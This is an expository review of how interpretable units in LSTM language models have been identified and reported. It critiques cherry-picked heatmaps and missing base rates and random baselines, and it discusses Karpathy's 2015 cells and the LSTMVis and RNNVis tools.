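# Interpretable units in recurrent networks: cherry-picking, base rates and random baselines

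## Recurrent networks, memory cells and activation heatmaps

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each time step to the next, so its output can depend on everything that came before. Engineers have built such networks for translation, speech recognition, handwriting generation and language modelling (predicting how a text continues). The best-known design is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. In addition to the hidden state, it has a second vector of memory cells, which can hold a value over many steps.

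A unit is one dimension of either vector, followed on its own. An activation heatmap colours each character of a text according to the value of one unit at that point. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) includes a striking example in which the colour comes on where a quotation opens and goes off where it closes. Researchers disagree about what such a heatmap shows. A reader might conclude that the network contains a quotation detector, that it is full of such detectors, that training built them, or that the network would predict worse without them. One heatmap is very weak evidence for most of these conclusions.

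### Predicting the next character

A character-level language model receives a text one character at a time and, at each step, assigns a probability to every character that could come next. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, illustrates this with the word "hello" and a four-letter alphabet. The word provides four training examples, in which the correct next letter is "e" after "h", "l" after "he", "l" after "hel", and "o" after "hell". Each letter enters the network as a list of four numbers, with a one in that letter's place and zeros elsewhere, and the network returns four scores, one for each possible next letter.

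In Karpathy's example, the input "h" produces a score of 1.0 for "h", 2.2 for "e", −3.0 for "l" and 4.1 for "o". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The correct letter, "e", gets about 12.5% and the wrong letter "o" gets about 84%. The loss at this step is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct letter, which is about 2.08 here. A network that put all its probability on the correct letter would have a loss of zero.

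Training starts from random weights. In each round, an algorithm calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Nobody labels the quotation marks, but the network can still learn to track them because tracking them can lower the loss. A closing mark is a likely next character after a full stop inside a quotation but not after one in ordinary narration, and the opening mark that distinguishes the two cases may be two hundred characters back. Memory helps here for the same reason it does in "hello", where a different letter follows each "l", so the current letter is not enough to predict the next one.

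### What the gates do

A plain recurrent network recomputes its whole hidden state at every step, so anything old has to survive a fresh round of multiplication and squashing each time. An LSTM changes its memory cells by addition instead. For a single cell, in the notation of Karpathy and colleagues, the update is

$$c_t = f \cdot c_{t-1} + i \cdot g$$

$$h_t = o \cdot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the value in the cell after step $t$, and $h_t$ is the matching entry of the hidden state, which is all that the rest of the network receives. The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The letters $f$, $i$ and $o$ stand for gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1:

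- The forget gate $f$ multiplies the old value. The name runs backwards: as *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015) explains, a forget gate at 1 keeps everything and a forget gate at 0 wipes the cell.
- The input gate $i$ sets how much of a candidate value $g$, itself between −1 and 1, enters the cell.
- The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell's content shows in the hidden state.

Each gate uses its own learned weights to compute a weighted sum of the current input and the previous hidden state. It passes the sum through the sigmoid function σ, which maps large negative numbers to nearly 0 and large positive ones to nearly 1. The candidate $g$ comes from a similar sum passed through tanh. The original LSTM had only two gates; Gers and colleagues added the forget gate later, according to *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018).

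### A quotation cell built by hand

Karpathy and colleagues remark that writing down weights for a cell that tracks quotations is a simple exercise. The cell must be able to hold its value and clear it. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) gives the settings for both: $i=0$ and $f=1$ hold the value, and $i=f=0$ resets it to zero. Setting $i=1$ and $g=1$ switches the cell on.

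One complication is that the plain typewriter quotation mark is the same character at both ends, so the gates have to take the cell's own state into account. Let $q$ be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the cell's previous entry in the hidden state. These weights do the job:

$$f = \sigma(10 - 20q) \qquad i = \sigma(-10 + 20q - 40h)$$

Fix $g$ and $o$ at practically 1. On an ordinary character $f$ is near 1 and $i$ is near 0, so nothing changes. On a quotation mark $f$ drops to about 0. If the cell was empty, $h$ is 0, the sum inside $i$ is +10, and the cell fills to 1. If the cell was already full, $h$ is tanh(1), or about 0.76, the sum comes to about −20, and nothing enters to replace what the forget gate has just erased. For the sentence *She said "yes" and left.* the cell goes through these values, with the gates rounded:

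| Character | $i$ | $f$ | $c_t$ | $\tanh(c_t)$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything up to the opening mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | neutral |
| " (opening) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | blue |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | blue |
| e | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | blue |
| s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | blue |
| " (closing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neutral |
| everything after the closing mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | neutral |

The rounding is an idealisation. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) uses a "saturated" LSTM whose gates are exactly 0 or 1, but a real sigmoid never reaches either value, so the cell leaks. At $f = \sigma(10)$, about 0.999955, a full cell takes some 15,000 characters to lose half its value, which is long enough for almost any quotation. At $f = 0.9$ it takes about seven characters, and at $f = 0.5$, roughly the gate's value with small random starting weights, it takes one.

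The same parts also make a counter. If $i$ and $f$ are 1 and $g$ is a small constant, the cell's value increases by a fixed amount at every character until a line break resets it.

The last column of the table is the heatmap. To make one, a researcher runs the network over a text, records the unit's value at every character, and colours each character by that value. Karpathy and colleagues colour by $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. In the toy sentence, the opening mark and the letters of "yes" are blue. Everything else is neutral, including the closing mark, because the colour shows the cell's value after the network has read the character. If $g$ were −1, and the sign of the $h$ term in the input gate were flipped to match, the blue characters would be red instead, but the cell would carry the same information.

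Someone who did not build the cell can only infer its rule from the colours, which also fit other rules. For example, a unit that switches on at any quotation mark following a space and switches off four characters later would produce an identical heatmap on this sentence. Testing the cell on a longer quotation would reveal the difference.

Someone also has to choose which unit to show. The alternative is to display the whole state, with a row for every unit and a column for every time step. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), which describes a software tool for exploring these networks, notes that this display scales badly as units multiply, that colour conveys numbers poorly, and that the layout draws attention to which units are adjacent, although their order is arbitrary. Coloured text avoids these problems by showing only one unit. The largest single-layer LSTM that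 Karpathy and colleagues trained had 512 memory cells, so a complete set of heatmaps for one page of text would run to 512 pages.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in this field, describes one failure mode as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim from it. This can easily happen with heatmaps, because researchers can present the same picture as evidence for increasingly strong claims.

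The weakest claim is that a unit of the described kind exists. A heatmap suggests this, and a score on new text can test it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sets the standard that a unit should be active on all the inputs that fit its description and on no others. A quotation unit can therefore fail by being inactive inside a quotation or active outside one. Reading only passages where the unit is active can reveal activity outside quotations, but not the quotations it missed.

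*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses six pictures to show why checking only the inputs that activate a unit can mislead. The pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active only on the dogs and the cat. Those three are all pets and all animals, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score if only the active pictures are checked. The paper recommends a score that falls when a description is too broad or too narrow, such as intersection over union, which is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. "Pet" then scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. The paper also recommends scoring a description on separate data from the data that suggested it, because a description will fit the examples it came from. In the rest of this report, a unit is clean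 if its value follows one property that a person can name, as measured by a stated score and threshold.

Good heatmaps, however many, cannot establish that clean units are common, because that is a claim about all the units. Establishing it requires the base rate, which is the share of all units examined that pass the stated criterion. Suppose a researcher scores each of a network's 500 cells against ten properties, such as being inside a quotation or inside brackets. If ten cells pass, the base rate is 2%. If 300 pass, it is 60%. A figure showing the best four cells could look the same in both cases. Cherry-picking hides this difference, because it means reporting the most striking units without saying how many the researcher examined or how the rest behaved. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that people who inspect visualisations can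 cherry-pick without intending to.

The number of properties matters as well as the number of units. Testing 500 cells for ten properties takes 5,000 comparisons. If an unrelated pair passes the threshold by chance once in a thousand tries, about five clean matches should appear even in a network where no cell tracks any of the properties, which makes the ten passes above less impressive. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging demonstration in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to emotional scenes because the analysis didn't correct for this problem.

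To claim that training produced the units, a researcher must compare the trained network with an untrained one. Some units in an untrained network will also respond to quotation marks in some way, because the marks reach them through random weights and the memory cells carry part of their old contents forward. In *PhysSAE*, a study of networks that solve physical equations, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make the general point that a high correlation shows that a property is present, but not that training put it there.

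The random baseline is what the same search finds once the learned structure is removed. The most direct way to get one is to keep the architecture and randomise the weights. In the running example, if the search finds nine clean cells out of 500 in an untrained network, compared with ten in the trained one, training has little to do with the result, but if it finds none in the untrained network, the ten become interesting. Several random networks are better than one, since a single network may be unrepresentative. Patil and colleagues use five untrained networks for each equation, add networks trained on other equations, and count a result only when it exceeds the 95th percentile of the combined group.

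Shuffling the labels takes less computation, but it can be far too easy a test for this purpose. Patil and colleagues reject it for their data because shuffling destroys smoothness, so any smooth signal beats the shuffled version. Text has the same problem, because quotations come in long unbroken runs and many memory cells change slowly. Shuffling scatters the "inside a quotation" labels across the characters, so almost any slow cell that happens to overlap a few quotations will match the real labels better than the shuffled ones. Sliding the labels along the text by a random distance is a fairer test because it keeps the runs intact.

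None of this shows whether the network relies on the unit. The hand-built cell tracks quotations perfectly, but if every weight leading from it to the rest of the network is zero, deleting it changes no predictions. A heatmap provides evidence for only the first of two conditions that *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) distinguishes. The first, Information, is that a component's activity carries information about a property. The second, Use, is that the system uses that information to perform its task.

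Evidence of Use comes from changing a unit's value and observing the effect. The usual method is ablation, in which the researcher fixes the value, often at zero, and measures the change in the network's performance. Huang and colleagues substitute the value the unit takes on another input and check whether the output changes to match. For a quotation cell, a researcher could substitute the "outside" value halfway through a quotation and see whether the probability of a closing mark falls.

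Leavitt and Morcos rank hypotheses of this kind by strength, and more specific predictions rank higher. "We should find selective units" is near the bottom, partly because it includes no chance level to beat. "Ablating them should lower accuracy" is better. Their strong version predicts that the damage will fall on inputs containing the feature, in proportion to how selective the unit is. They set this against a rival prediction that removing a combination of units will do more harm. The rival matters because a network may hold the same information in several places, in which case ablating one cell could do nothing even though the network keeps track of quotations.

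Harding also requires that the component be able to misrepresent the property. This suggests a way to test a quotation cell without ablation. Researchers can check whether, in a passage where the cell misses a closing mark and stays on, the network keeps predicting as if the speaker were still talking.

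## The case for reporting a few striking cells

Anyone can write down weights for a quotation cell, but as far as Karpathy and colleagues knew in 2015, nobody had shown that an LSTM trained on ordinary text would learn such weights by itself. It was reasonable to doubt that one would, because training might settle on something much messier, and because, to save computation, it ignores connections between characters that are too far apart. The 2015 paper answers this doubt with examples. A few good examples are enough to show that training can produce such cells, but not enough to support some of the conclusions that readers later drew from them.

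### Two texts and sixty-six networks

Karpathy and colleagues chose two texts with very different amounts of structure. Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) is almost entirely plain English. The source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million characters) is full of brackets, comments and indentation. The paper reports results for 66 networks with one, two or three layers, each trained on one of the texts. They include LSTMs, plain recurrent networks, and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but simpler, with no separate memory cells. The one-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 memory cells. The deeper ones had narrower layers, so that networks in the same size class had about the same number of weights.

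The cells in the paper's heatmaps come from the best LSTM on each text. Judging by test loss, these were a two-layer network for Linux and a three-layer network for *War and Peace*, each with about 1.3 million weights. The weight counts imply very roughly 600 memory cells in the Linux network and 700 in the *War and Peace* network.

During training, the algorithm traced each prediction error back through at most 100 characters, but the cells can hold information for longer. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), describes the usual arrangement, in which the hidden state carries forward indefinitely while the learning signal goes back only a limited number of steps. A network trained this way can retain information about an opening quotation mark for 300 characters, even though the learning signal never directly connects the two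 ends of a quotation that long.

### The cells on display

Karpathy shows four more units in the blog post of May 2015, from a network trained on Wikipedia's source text. Together the two publications describe these units:

| Training text | Unit | What the colours show |
|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | Line length | Starts high after a line break and fades with each character until the next one |
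| *War and Peace* | Quotation | On inside quotation marks |
| Linux | If-condition | On inside the parentheses that follow "if" |
| Linux | String or comment | On inside strings and comments |
| Linux | Indentation | Stronger the more deeply a block of code is indented |
| Wikipedia | Web address | On inside a URL, off outside |
| Wikipedia | Double bracket | On inside double square brackets, from the second opening bracket |
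| Wikipedia | Position in brackets | Changes steadily from the opening brackets to the closing ones |
| Wikipedia | "www" | Switches off sharply after the first "w" |

The Wikipedia pictures colour entries of the hidden state, while the paper's pictures colour memory cells.

The quotation cell is the most impressive of these because it stays on for about 230 characters in one passage, more than twice the reach of the learning signal. To keep half its value for that long with nothing added to it, a memory cell needs a forget gate that averages about 0.997. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every step, so a forget gate that stays near 1 on ordinary letters can preserve the cell's value beyond 100 characters.

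Another of their measurements fits this explanation, though only at very short range. Early in training, the LSTM's predictions are most like those of a simple network that sees only one previous character, and later like those of networks that see two, three and then four.

The paper also includes one measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of cell. For every gate in an LSTM, the researchers recorded how often it was above 0.9 or below 0.1. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so the cells they control mostly keep what they have and add to it. This is good evidence that cells with some memory were a regular feature of the network. However, 0.9 is a loose threshold, since a cell still loses its contents quickly when its forget gate is at that value. The measurement also doesn't show what the cells were remembering.

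### Why one clear example is enough

Doubters held that training would not find cells like these. That is a claim about every trained network, so one such cell in one network refutes it. Choosing the best example is the right way to make this argument, just as a mathematician can refute a conjecture with a single counterexample, even an unrepresentative one. The charge of cherry-picking therefore does little to weaken the claim that such cells exist.

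The example does have to be genuine, though. With hundreds of cells to look through and a free choice of passage, a researcher could find a cell that matches some pattern by luck. This is unlikely for a quotation cell, which has to switch at the right characters again and again and stay steady for long stretches in between. A chance match is much more plausible for the "www" unit, which only has to change at one character. Karpathy and colleagues describe the cells as tracking quotations and comments "reliably", but they report no score for any cell on new text, so we don't know how often the quotation cell fails.

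The cell must also be a product of training, but neither publication reports running the same search on an untrained network. This is a serious omission for the "www" unit, which only has to react to a letter. It matters less for the quotation cell, because the starting weights in the paper were all between −0.08 and 0.08, and with weights that small every cell loses its stored value far too quickly to stay steady through a 230-character quotation.

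Quotation cells have also turned up elsewhere. Towards Data Science's *Visualising LSTM Activations in Keras*, a programming tutorial, describes a network with two LSTM layers trained on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The tutorial's author looked at all 512 cells in the second layer and found one that is active inside quotation marks. Again there was no score, but finding such a cell with a different book and different software makes it less likely that the original was a fluke. That such cells exist seems to me the one claim in this literature that hardly needs arguing.

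*Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017), a survey of attempts to combine neural networks with logic, accepts that such "task cells" exist and concludes that they bring LSTMs closer to symbolic interpretability and away from a completely distributed system, in which no single unit means anything. One good cell is enough to rule out a completely distributed system. But how close an LSTM comes to a symbolic system depends on how much of the network consists of such cells, which a handful of examples can't show.

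### The comparison with a 20-character memory

Karpathy and colleagues had a second argument for long-range memory, which didn't involve looking at cells. They compared their networks with n-gram models, which predict the next character from counts of what followed the previous *n* characters in the training text. The largest n-gram model could use only the previous 20 characters.

On the Linux code, the best LSTM had a loss of 0.84, against 0.889 for the 20-gram model. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 43% on the correct character, against 41%. On *War and Peace*, a GRU had a loss of 1.077 and the best LSTM 1.082, against 1.195 for the 20-gram model. The sampling error was under 0.004 in every case, too small to explain these gaps. The recurrent networks also took up at most 11 megabytes each, while the 20-gram model took up 3 gigabytes.

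The researchers call this only "weak evidence" that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back. Their n-gram models used a smoothing method intended for words, which may not suit characters, so the networks could have outperformed them partly by handling short contexts better. The Linux result also calls for caution because the n-gram model was still improving as its context grew, from 0.933 at nine characters to 0.889 at 20, and an even longer context might have narrowed the gap. On *War and Peace*, the n-gram model had stopped improving at seven characters.

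A breakdown by character is more convincing. In *War and Peace*, the characters where the LSTM had its largest advantages include the carriage return, which comes about every 70 characters, and the quotation mark. In the Linux code, they include several kinds of bracket. The researchers then grouped the closing braces in the Linux code by their distance from the matching opening brace. Within 20 characters, the LSTM did only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Beyond that distance, the opening brace was outside the 20-gram model's context, and that model's performance stayed roughly flat. The LSTM's advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters and then slowly declined. This pattern is hard to explain unless the network remembers something about the opening brace.

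These numbers don't show that the cells in the heatmaps store the information, because they all describe the output of the whole network. A network that tracked quotations in one interpretable cell could produce the same probabilities as one that spread the information over 200 cells that are hard to interpret. The line-length cell does seem well suited to predicting carriage returns, as the researchers note, but they did not remove it to see whether those predictions got worse. The best Linux score, 0.829, came from a GRU, and the paper shows no units from that network.

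Their error analysis suggests that long-range tracking is a small part of what a large LSTM learns. Increasing the model from 50,000 to 1.3 million weights removed about 44,000 errors on *War and Peace*. An n-gram model with at most nine characters of context could have fixed about 36,000 of them. If most of the extra capacity went into short patterns, it would not be surprising if most cells looked like noise to someone searching for quotations and brackets.

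### How the cells were chosen

Karpathy is fairly open about selection in the blog post, although one sentence is misleading. He first says that the colours in the Wikipedia pictures show "a randomly chosen neuron". A few lines later, he introduces the four units as ones he found and thought interesting or interpretable, and adds "(many also aren't)". Only the second description can be right for these four, because if 5% of units are interpretable, as he estimates in the post, four random picks would all be interpretable about once in 160,000 tries.

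Karpathy writes that a large portion of the cells do nothing interpretable, but that "about 5%" have learned quite interesting and interpretable algorithms. In the post, he gives no criterion for counting a cell as one of these, and he doesn't say how many cells he examined or list the ones that qualified. It is also unclear which network he means, because the sentence comes just after pictures from the Wikipedia model and before pictures from other models.

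The wording also conflates being interpretable with being interesting. A cell that switches on at every space is easy to interpret but not very interesting, so it might have been left out of the 5%. A cell that seemed to track a feature in one passage but failed in the next might have been included. The figure could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of clean units, even without sampling error.

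The denominator is also uncertain because researchers may filter the units before inspecting any. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes ways of doing this, such as selecting units with high or low variance or ignoring those that never activate. Five percent of the remaining units could be a much smaller share of the whole network.

The 5% estimate seems to be an impression from browsing cells. The best account of its origin is in CS231n's *RNNs & LSTMs*, a set of unofficial notes on a Stanford lecture from winter 2016. When asked how to find out what a cell responds to, the lecturer said that you go through the cells manually, that most look random, and that in 5% you spot something interesting.

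The notes give the number of cells as 21,000, which doesn't fit the networks in the paper. This may be a typo for 2,100, since the blog post mentions three-layer Linux models with about 10 million weights, and a network of that size would have around 700 cells per layer. Five percent of 2,100 is about 100 cells, while five percent of each of the paper's two networks would be 30 to 35. Either way, the public has seen only a small fraction of the cells that the estimate implies.

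The paper gives no percentage. Its figure shows "several examples", and the text reports "multiple" interpretable cells, which is enough for the argument that such cells exist. The conclusion less carefully describes the long-range interactions that the networks learn as "often interpretable", which is a claim about frequency, and the paper contains no count to support it.

Karpathy calls many of his interpretations "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed, and he hedges most of the captions with words like "might" and "perhaps". But later in the same post he writes that one cell gradually tuned itself into a quotation detector because this helps the network perform its task. Besides claiming that the cell exists, he is now making claims about how it developed during training and that the network uses it. The heatmap doesn't establish either of these additional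 claims.

### What happened to the 5%

Later accounts mostly repeat the pictures but leave out the rate. The Stanford slides by Fei-Fei and colleagues, which share two of the 2015 paper's three authors, still show the quotation, line-length, if-statement, comment and code-depth cells. Their heading, "Searching for interpretable cells", indicates that the cells had to be searched for, but the slides give no rate. Thomas (2025), in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, rebuilds the text generator with modern software and calls the identification of these neurons "amazing", also without giving a rate. Leavitt and Morcos cite the 2015 paper among studies whose influence shows how much selective units appeal to researchers.

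The University of Edinburgh lecture slides *Recurrent Neural Networks (RNNs)* omit the percentage, but after the quotation and if-statement cells they show another example with the comment that many neurons "are not so easily interpretable". Their summary is that some neurons in recurrent networks are interpretable, which is about as much as the 2015 evidence supports.

SuperDataScience's *LSTM Practical Intuition*, a tutorial from a training company, keeps the figure but inverts it, crediting Karpathy with the view that about 95% of cells are like one whose behaviour nobody can understand. Karpathy's original sentence doesn't quite imply this, since a cell that isn't "quite interesting" may still be comprehensible. The tutorial also claims, without evidence, that these cells make sense to machines.

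Of these accounts, only the *Alice* tutorial from Towards Data Science gives both the number of interpretable cells found and the total number of cells. Besides the quotation cell, it reports one cell that is active for a couple of words after a quoted sentence and one that is active on the first character of every word. That makes three cells out of 512, or about 0.6%, compared with about 26 cells at a rate of 5%.

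The difference may come mostly from the authors' methods rather than the networks. The *Alice* heatmaps colour text that the network generated, and errors in that text could hide a pattern. The author also passed each value through a sigmoid before colouring it, which squeezes the range from −1 to 1 into roughly 0.27 to 0.73 and makes the colours harder to tell apart. Neither author wrote down the criteria for calling a cell interpretable, so one may have been stricter.

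## The case for inspection as a source of hypotheses

People who build visualisation software tend to draw weaker conclusions from a striking unit than Karpathy's readers did. They treat inspection as a source of ideas about what a network has learned, and use separate tests to find out which ideas are right. Cherry-picking during inspection does little harm if someone then runs those tests, because a good hypothesis can come from an unrepresentative example.

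LSTMVis is the best-known tool of this kind. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues presented it in *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) as a way to "explore and form hypotheses" about hidden states, and Strobelt and colleagues published a longer journal version in 2018. The tool needs only each unit's value at each point in a text, so it works with any recurrent network. The team mostly used it on the memory cells of LSTMs, which they found easier to work with than the hidden state.

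### Choosing a phrase and a threshold

The team built seven interactive prototypes. The first showed the whole state as a grid of colours, which they dropped for the reasons described earlier, such as poor scaling. They replaced it with a line plot that has the words along the bottom and one line per unit, showing the unit's value at each word. A plot of 300 lines is hard to read, so the user has to filter it.

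In an early version, the user filtered by marking a range of values at every word. This was slow for long phrases and drew attention away from the text. The final design has a single threshold for the whole plot and works as follows:

1. The user drags across a phrase that might show something interesting, such as "a little prince".
2. The user sets a threshold $\ell$. A unit is "on" at a word if its value there is at least $\ell$, and LSTMVis selects the units that are on at every word of the phrase.
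3. The user can also require the units to be off at the word just before the phrase, just after it, or both.

In the paper's illustration, the user raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, then requires the units to be off at the "of" before the phrase and at the full stop after it. The remaining units switch on when the phrase starts and off when it ends.

With this procedure, the user starts from a piece of text and looks for the units associated with it, whereas someone browsing heatmaps starts from a unit and guesses what it does. The procedure also usually returns a set of units, so it can pick up a pattern that no single unit shows clearly.

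However, if the threshold is positive, LSTMVis would never select a cell that goes to −1 inside quotations, although such a cell is as informative as one that goes to +1.

### Ranking other passages

LSTMVis then searches the dataset for other passages where the same units are on. For a passage running from word $a$ to word $b$, it collects the units that stay on throughout:

$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

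Here $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit $c$ at word $t$. If $S_1$ is the set of units from the user's phrase, the tool ranks passages by the number of units that $S_1$ and $S_2$ share. It breaks ties in favor of passages with fewer additional units on, and also uses the passage's length. If the user required the units to be off at either edge of the phrase, the matches must meet the same condition. The datasets often have more than a million words, so the tool saves time by scoring only passages where a minimum number of the selected units are on.

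Suppose the user's phrase selects units 3, 17, 42 and 108. Three passages might then compare like this:

| Passage | Units on throughout | Shared units | Extra units | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 17, 42, 108 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3, 17, 42, 108, 200, 251, 260 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3, 17, 42 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Extra units only break ties, so B would still rank above C with a hundred of them. Intersection over union, the score Oikarinen and colleagues recommend for descriptions of units, would put C (0.75) ahead of B (0.57). The LSTMVis rule is reasonable for a search tool, since the user wants to know where else these units are on together. But a high rank doesn't mean the network is in a similar state overall.

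The user sees the top 50 matches as lines of text, with each word coloured by how many of the selected units are on. Next to them, the tool can display annotation tracks, strips of colour that show user-supplied labels such as parts of speech. If nearly all 50 matches have the same label, the user has a candidate description of the selected units. If the labels are mixed, the user should probably change the selection or drop the idea.

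A list of matches and a reading of only the passages where a unit is active both leave out the cases that the units missed. Ranking the matches by overlap with the first selection can also favour the user's first idea.

### What the developers found with it

The team first tried LSTMVis on an artificial language where they knew what to expect. Its strings consist of parentheses, nested up to four deep, and digits that give the current depth. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol. The lines in the plot moved mostly at the parentheses, which suggested that the units were tracking depth. When the team selected an opening parenthesis followed by a "4", several units were on at that point and at others with the same depth.

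One of those places was an empty pair of parentheses. This is the most useful detail in the example, because the digit 4 reveals the depth, and a unit that merely reacted to that digit would look like a depth counter in most passages. An empty pair has no digit, so the unit must be responding to the parentheses. The paper acknowledges that earlier work had already shown that recurrent networks can learn to count this way. The example therefore shows that the tool can find a known pattern, which is a sensible check before using it to look for unknown ones.

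In the second example, the team trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 units to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that linguists have labelled with grammatical structure. The network never saw the labels, but the team displayed them as annotation tracks. Selecting the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" brought up other noun phrases, which began with different words. Selecting "has invited", the start of a verb phrase, brought up mostly verb phrases. Noun phrases are very common in English, so some matches would be noun phrases by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why almost all of them were.

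Strobelt and colleagues write that "the tool itself cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis", and they followed up with a test outside LSTMVis. They recorded which units were on throughout each labelled noun phrase and verb phrase, then applied principal component analysis. This technique finds the directions in which the data vary most, so researchers can plot points with hundreds of dimensions in two. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate regions of the plot.

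This is much better evidence than a list of matches. It includes all the labelled phrases, so nobody could have picked only the good ones. The labels only colour the points afterwards, so the analysis can't have created the separation by fitting them.

However, the paper gives no accuracy figure for the separation and doesn't compare it with how well the words alone would separate the phrases. Noun phrases often contain words like "the" and "a", and verb phrases often contain words like "has" and "will". Units that reacted only to the current word might therefore separate the two groups fairly well, even if the network didn't represent phrases at all. The result is also about patterns across many units, so it doesn't show that any one of them is a noun-phrase unit.

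In the third example, the team trained an LSTM to predict the next chord in a collection of rock and pop songs containing about 219,000 chords. They found single units that turn on at the start of a standard chord progression and turn off when it resolves. The paper shows one unit for each of three progressions, including the opening of Pachelbel's Canon.

Like the 2015 heatmaps, these pictures show selected examples. Each pairs a typical instance of a progression with a unit that fits it. Repetition makes them easy to overrate. If a song repeats the same four chords, many of the network's units will also settle into a repeating cycle, and some will happen to switch on near the start. It is more convincing that the units stayed on through versions of a progression with different lengths.

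The longer version of the paper adds an example from genomics, in which the purpose was to debug a model.

### Rare single units

After the music example, the researchers add that they had examined many networks, including translation systems, summarisers and classifiers. They write that single meaningful units were rare in text, apart from a few for quotation marks, brackets and commas. They later said the same of biological data. They think single units are more meaningful where the data has regular long-term structure, as chord progressions do.

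This is interesting partly because the team reporting it was promoting a tool for looking at units and would benefit from finding plenty of good ones. The exceptions also overlap heavily with the cells that made the 2015 work famous, so those cells may have come from an unusually favourable part of what networks learn from text. But "rare" is as much an impression as Karpathy's 5%. The team doesn't report how many units it looked at or what it counted as meaningful, so the two statements could describe the same rate.

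The team also tried displays that summarise the whole state, but these revealed little. LSTMVis therefore has no good way to show a newcomer where to look. The user must start with a phrase in mind, and patterns that nobody thinks to select will stay hidden. The tool also works poorly with more than about 500 units.

### RNNVis and the average response to a word

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) argue in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* that line plots don't scale to hundreds or thousands of units, and that plotting raw values doesn't explain what each unit does. To provide an overview, their tool, RNNVis, summarises every unit by how it reacts to words.

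The summary is an average. Each time the network reads a given word, the tool records how much each unit's value changes, and it then averages the changes over all occurrences of the word. For memory cell $i$ and a word $w$ that occurs $N_w$ times, the expected response is

$$\hat{s}_i(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t:\, w_t = w} (c_{t,i} - c_{t-1,i})$$

RNNVis describes each unit by the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative. For example, in an LSTM with 200 memory cells per layer, Ming and colleagues found two cells that both respond to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. RNNVis finds both cells, while LSTMVis's threshold, which selects high values, could miss one.

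However, the average can hide the kind of cell that started this literature. The hand-built quotation cell's value rises by 1 at an opening mark and falls by 1 at a closing mark. The typewriter mark is the same character in both places, so in a text with 500 quotations, the 500 rises and 500 falls average to zero. The cell doesn't change on any other character, so its average response to every character is zero, even though it tracks quotations perfectly. RNNVis does let the user inspect the spread of a unit's responses to a word, which could reveal the cell, but the user would need a reason to look.

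RNNVis gives an overview of a network by sorting words and units into groups at the same time, so that the units in a group respond strongly to the words in the matching group. It shows the words as word clouds and the units as blocks of small squares. It can handle about 2,000 units in 20 groups. In the 200-cell network, one group of words contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained "would", "could", "should" and "will".

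A third group mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns. Ming and colleagues explain that these words all help to specify the noun that follows. That may be true, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the group, and someone determined to find a common thread in a list of words usually can. A fair test would be to predict which other words belong in the group and then check.

The researchers conclude from their experiments that information in the hidden state is "highly distributed". Their reasons are that almost every unit changes at each word and that each unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words. The first reason is weak, because the gates of an LSTM never close completely, so almost every unit will change a little at every word even in a network full of clean units. The second is better, but it depends on which words are in the set, since a unit that responds to every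 preposition and nothing else would be clean.

### From an idea to a test

RNNVis also provides the clearest example of inspection producing a useful hypothesis. A co-author who was an expert in language processing examined a 50-unit network that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. With two groups, the display separated words such as "love" and "awesome" from words such as "never" and "not". But strongly negative words like "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, even though they appeared in the reviews. The expert suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well, checked the data, and found about three positive reviews for every negative one.

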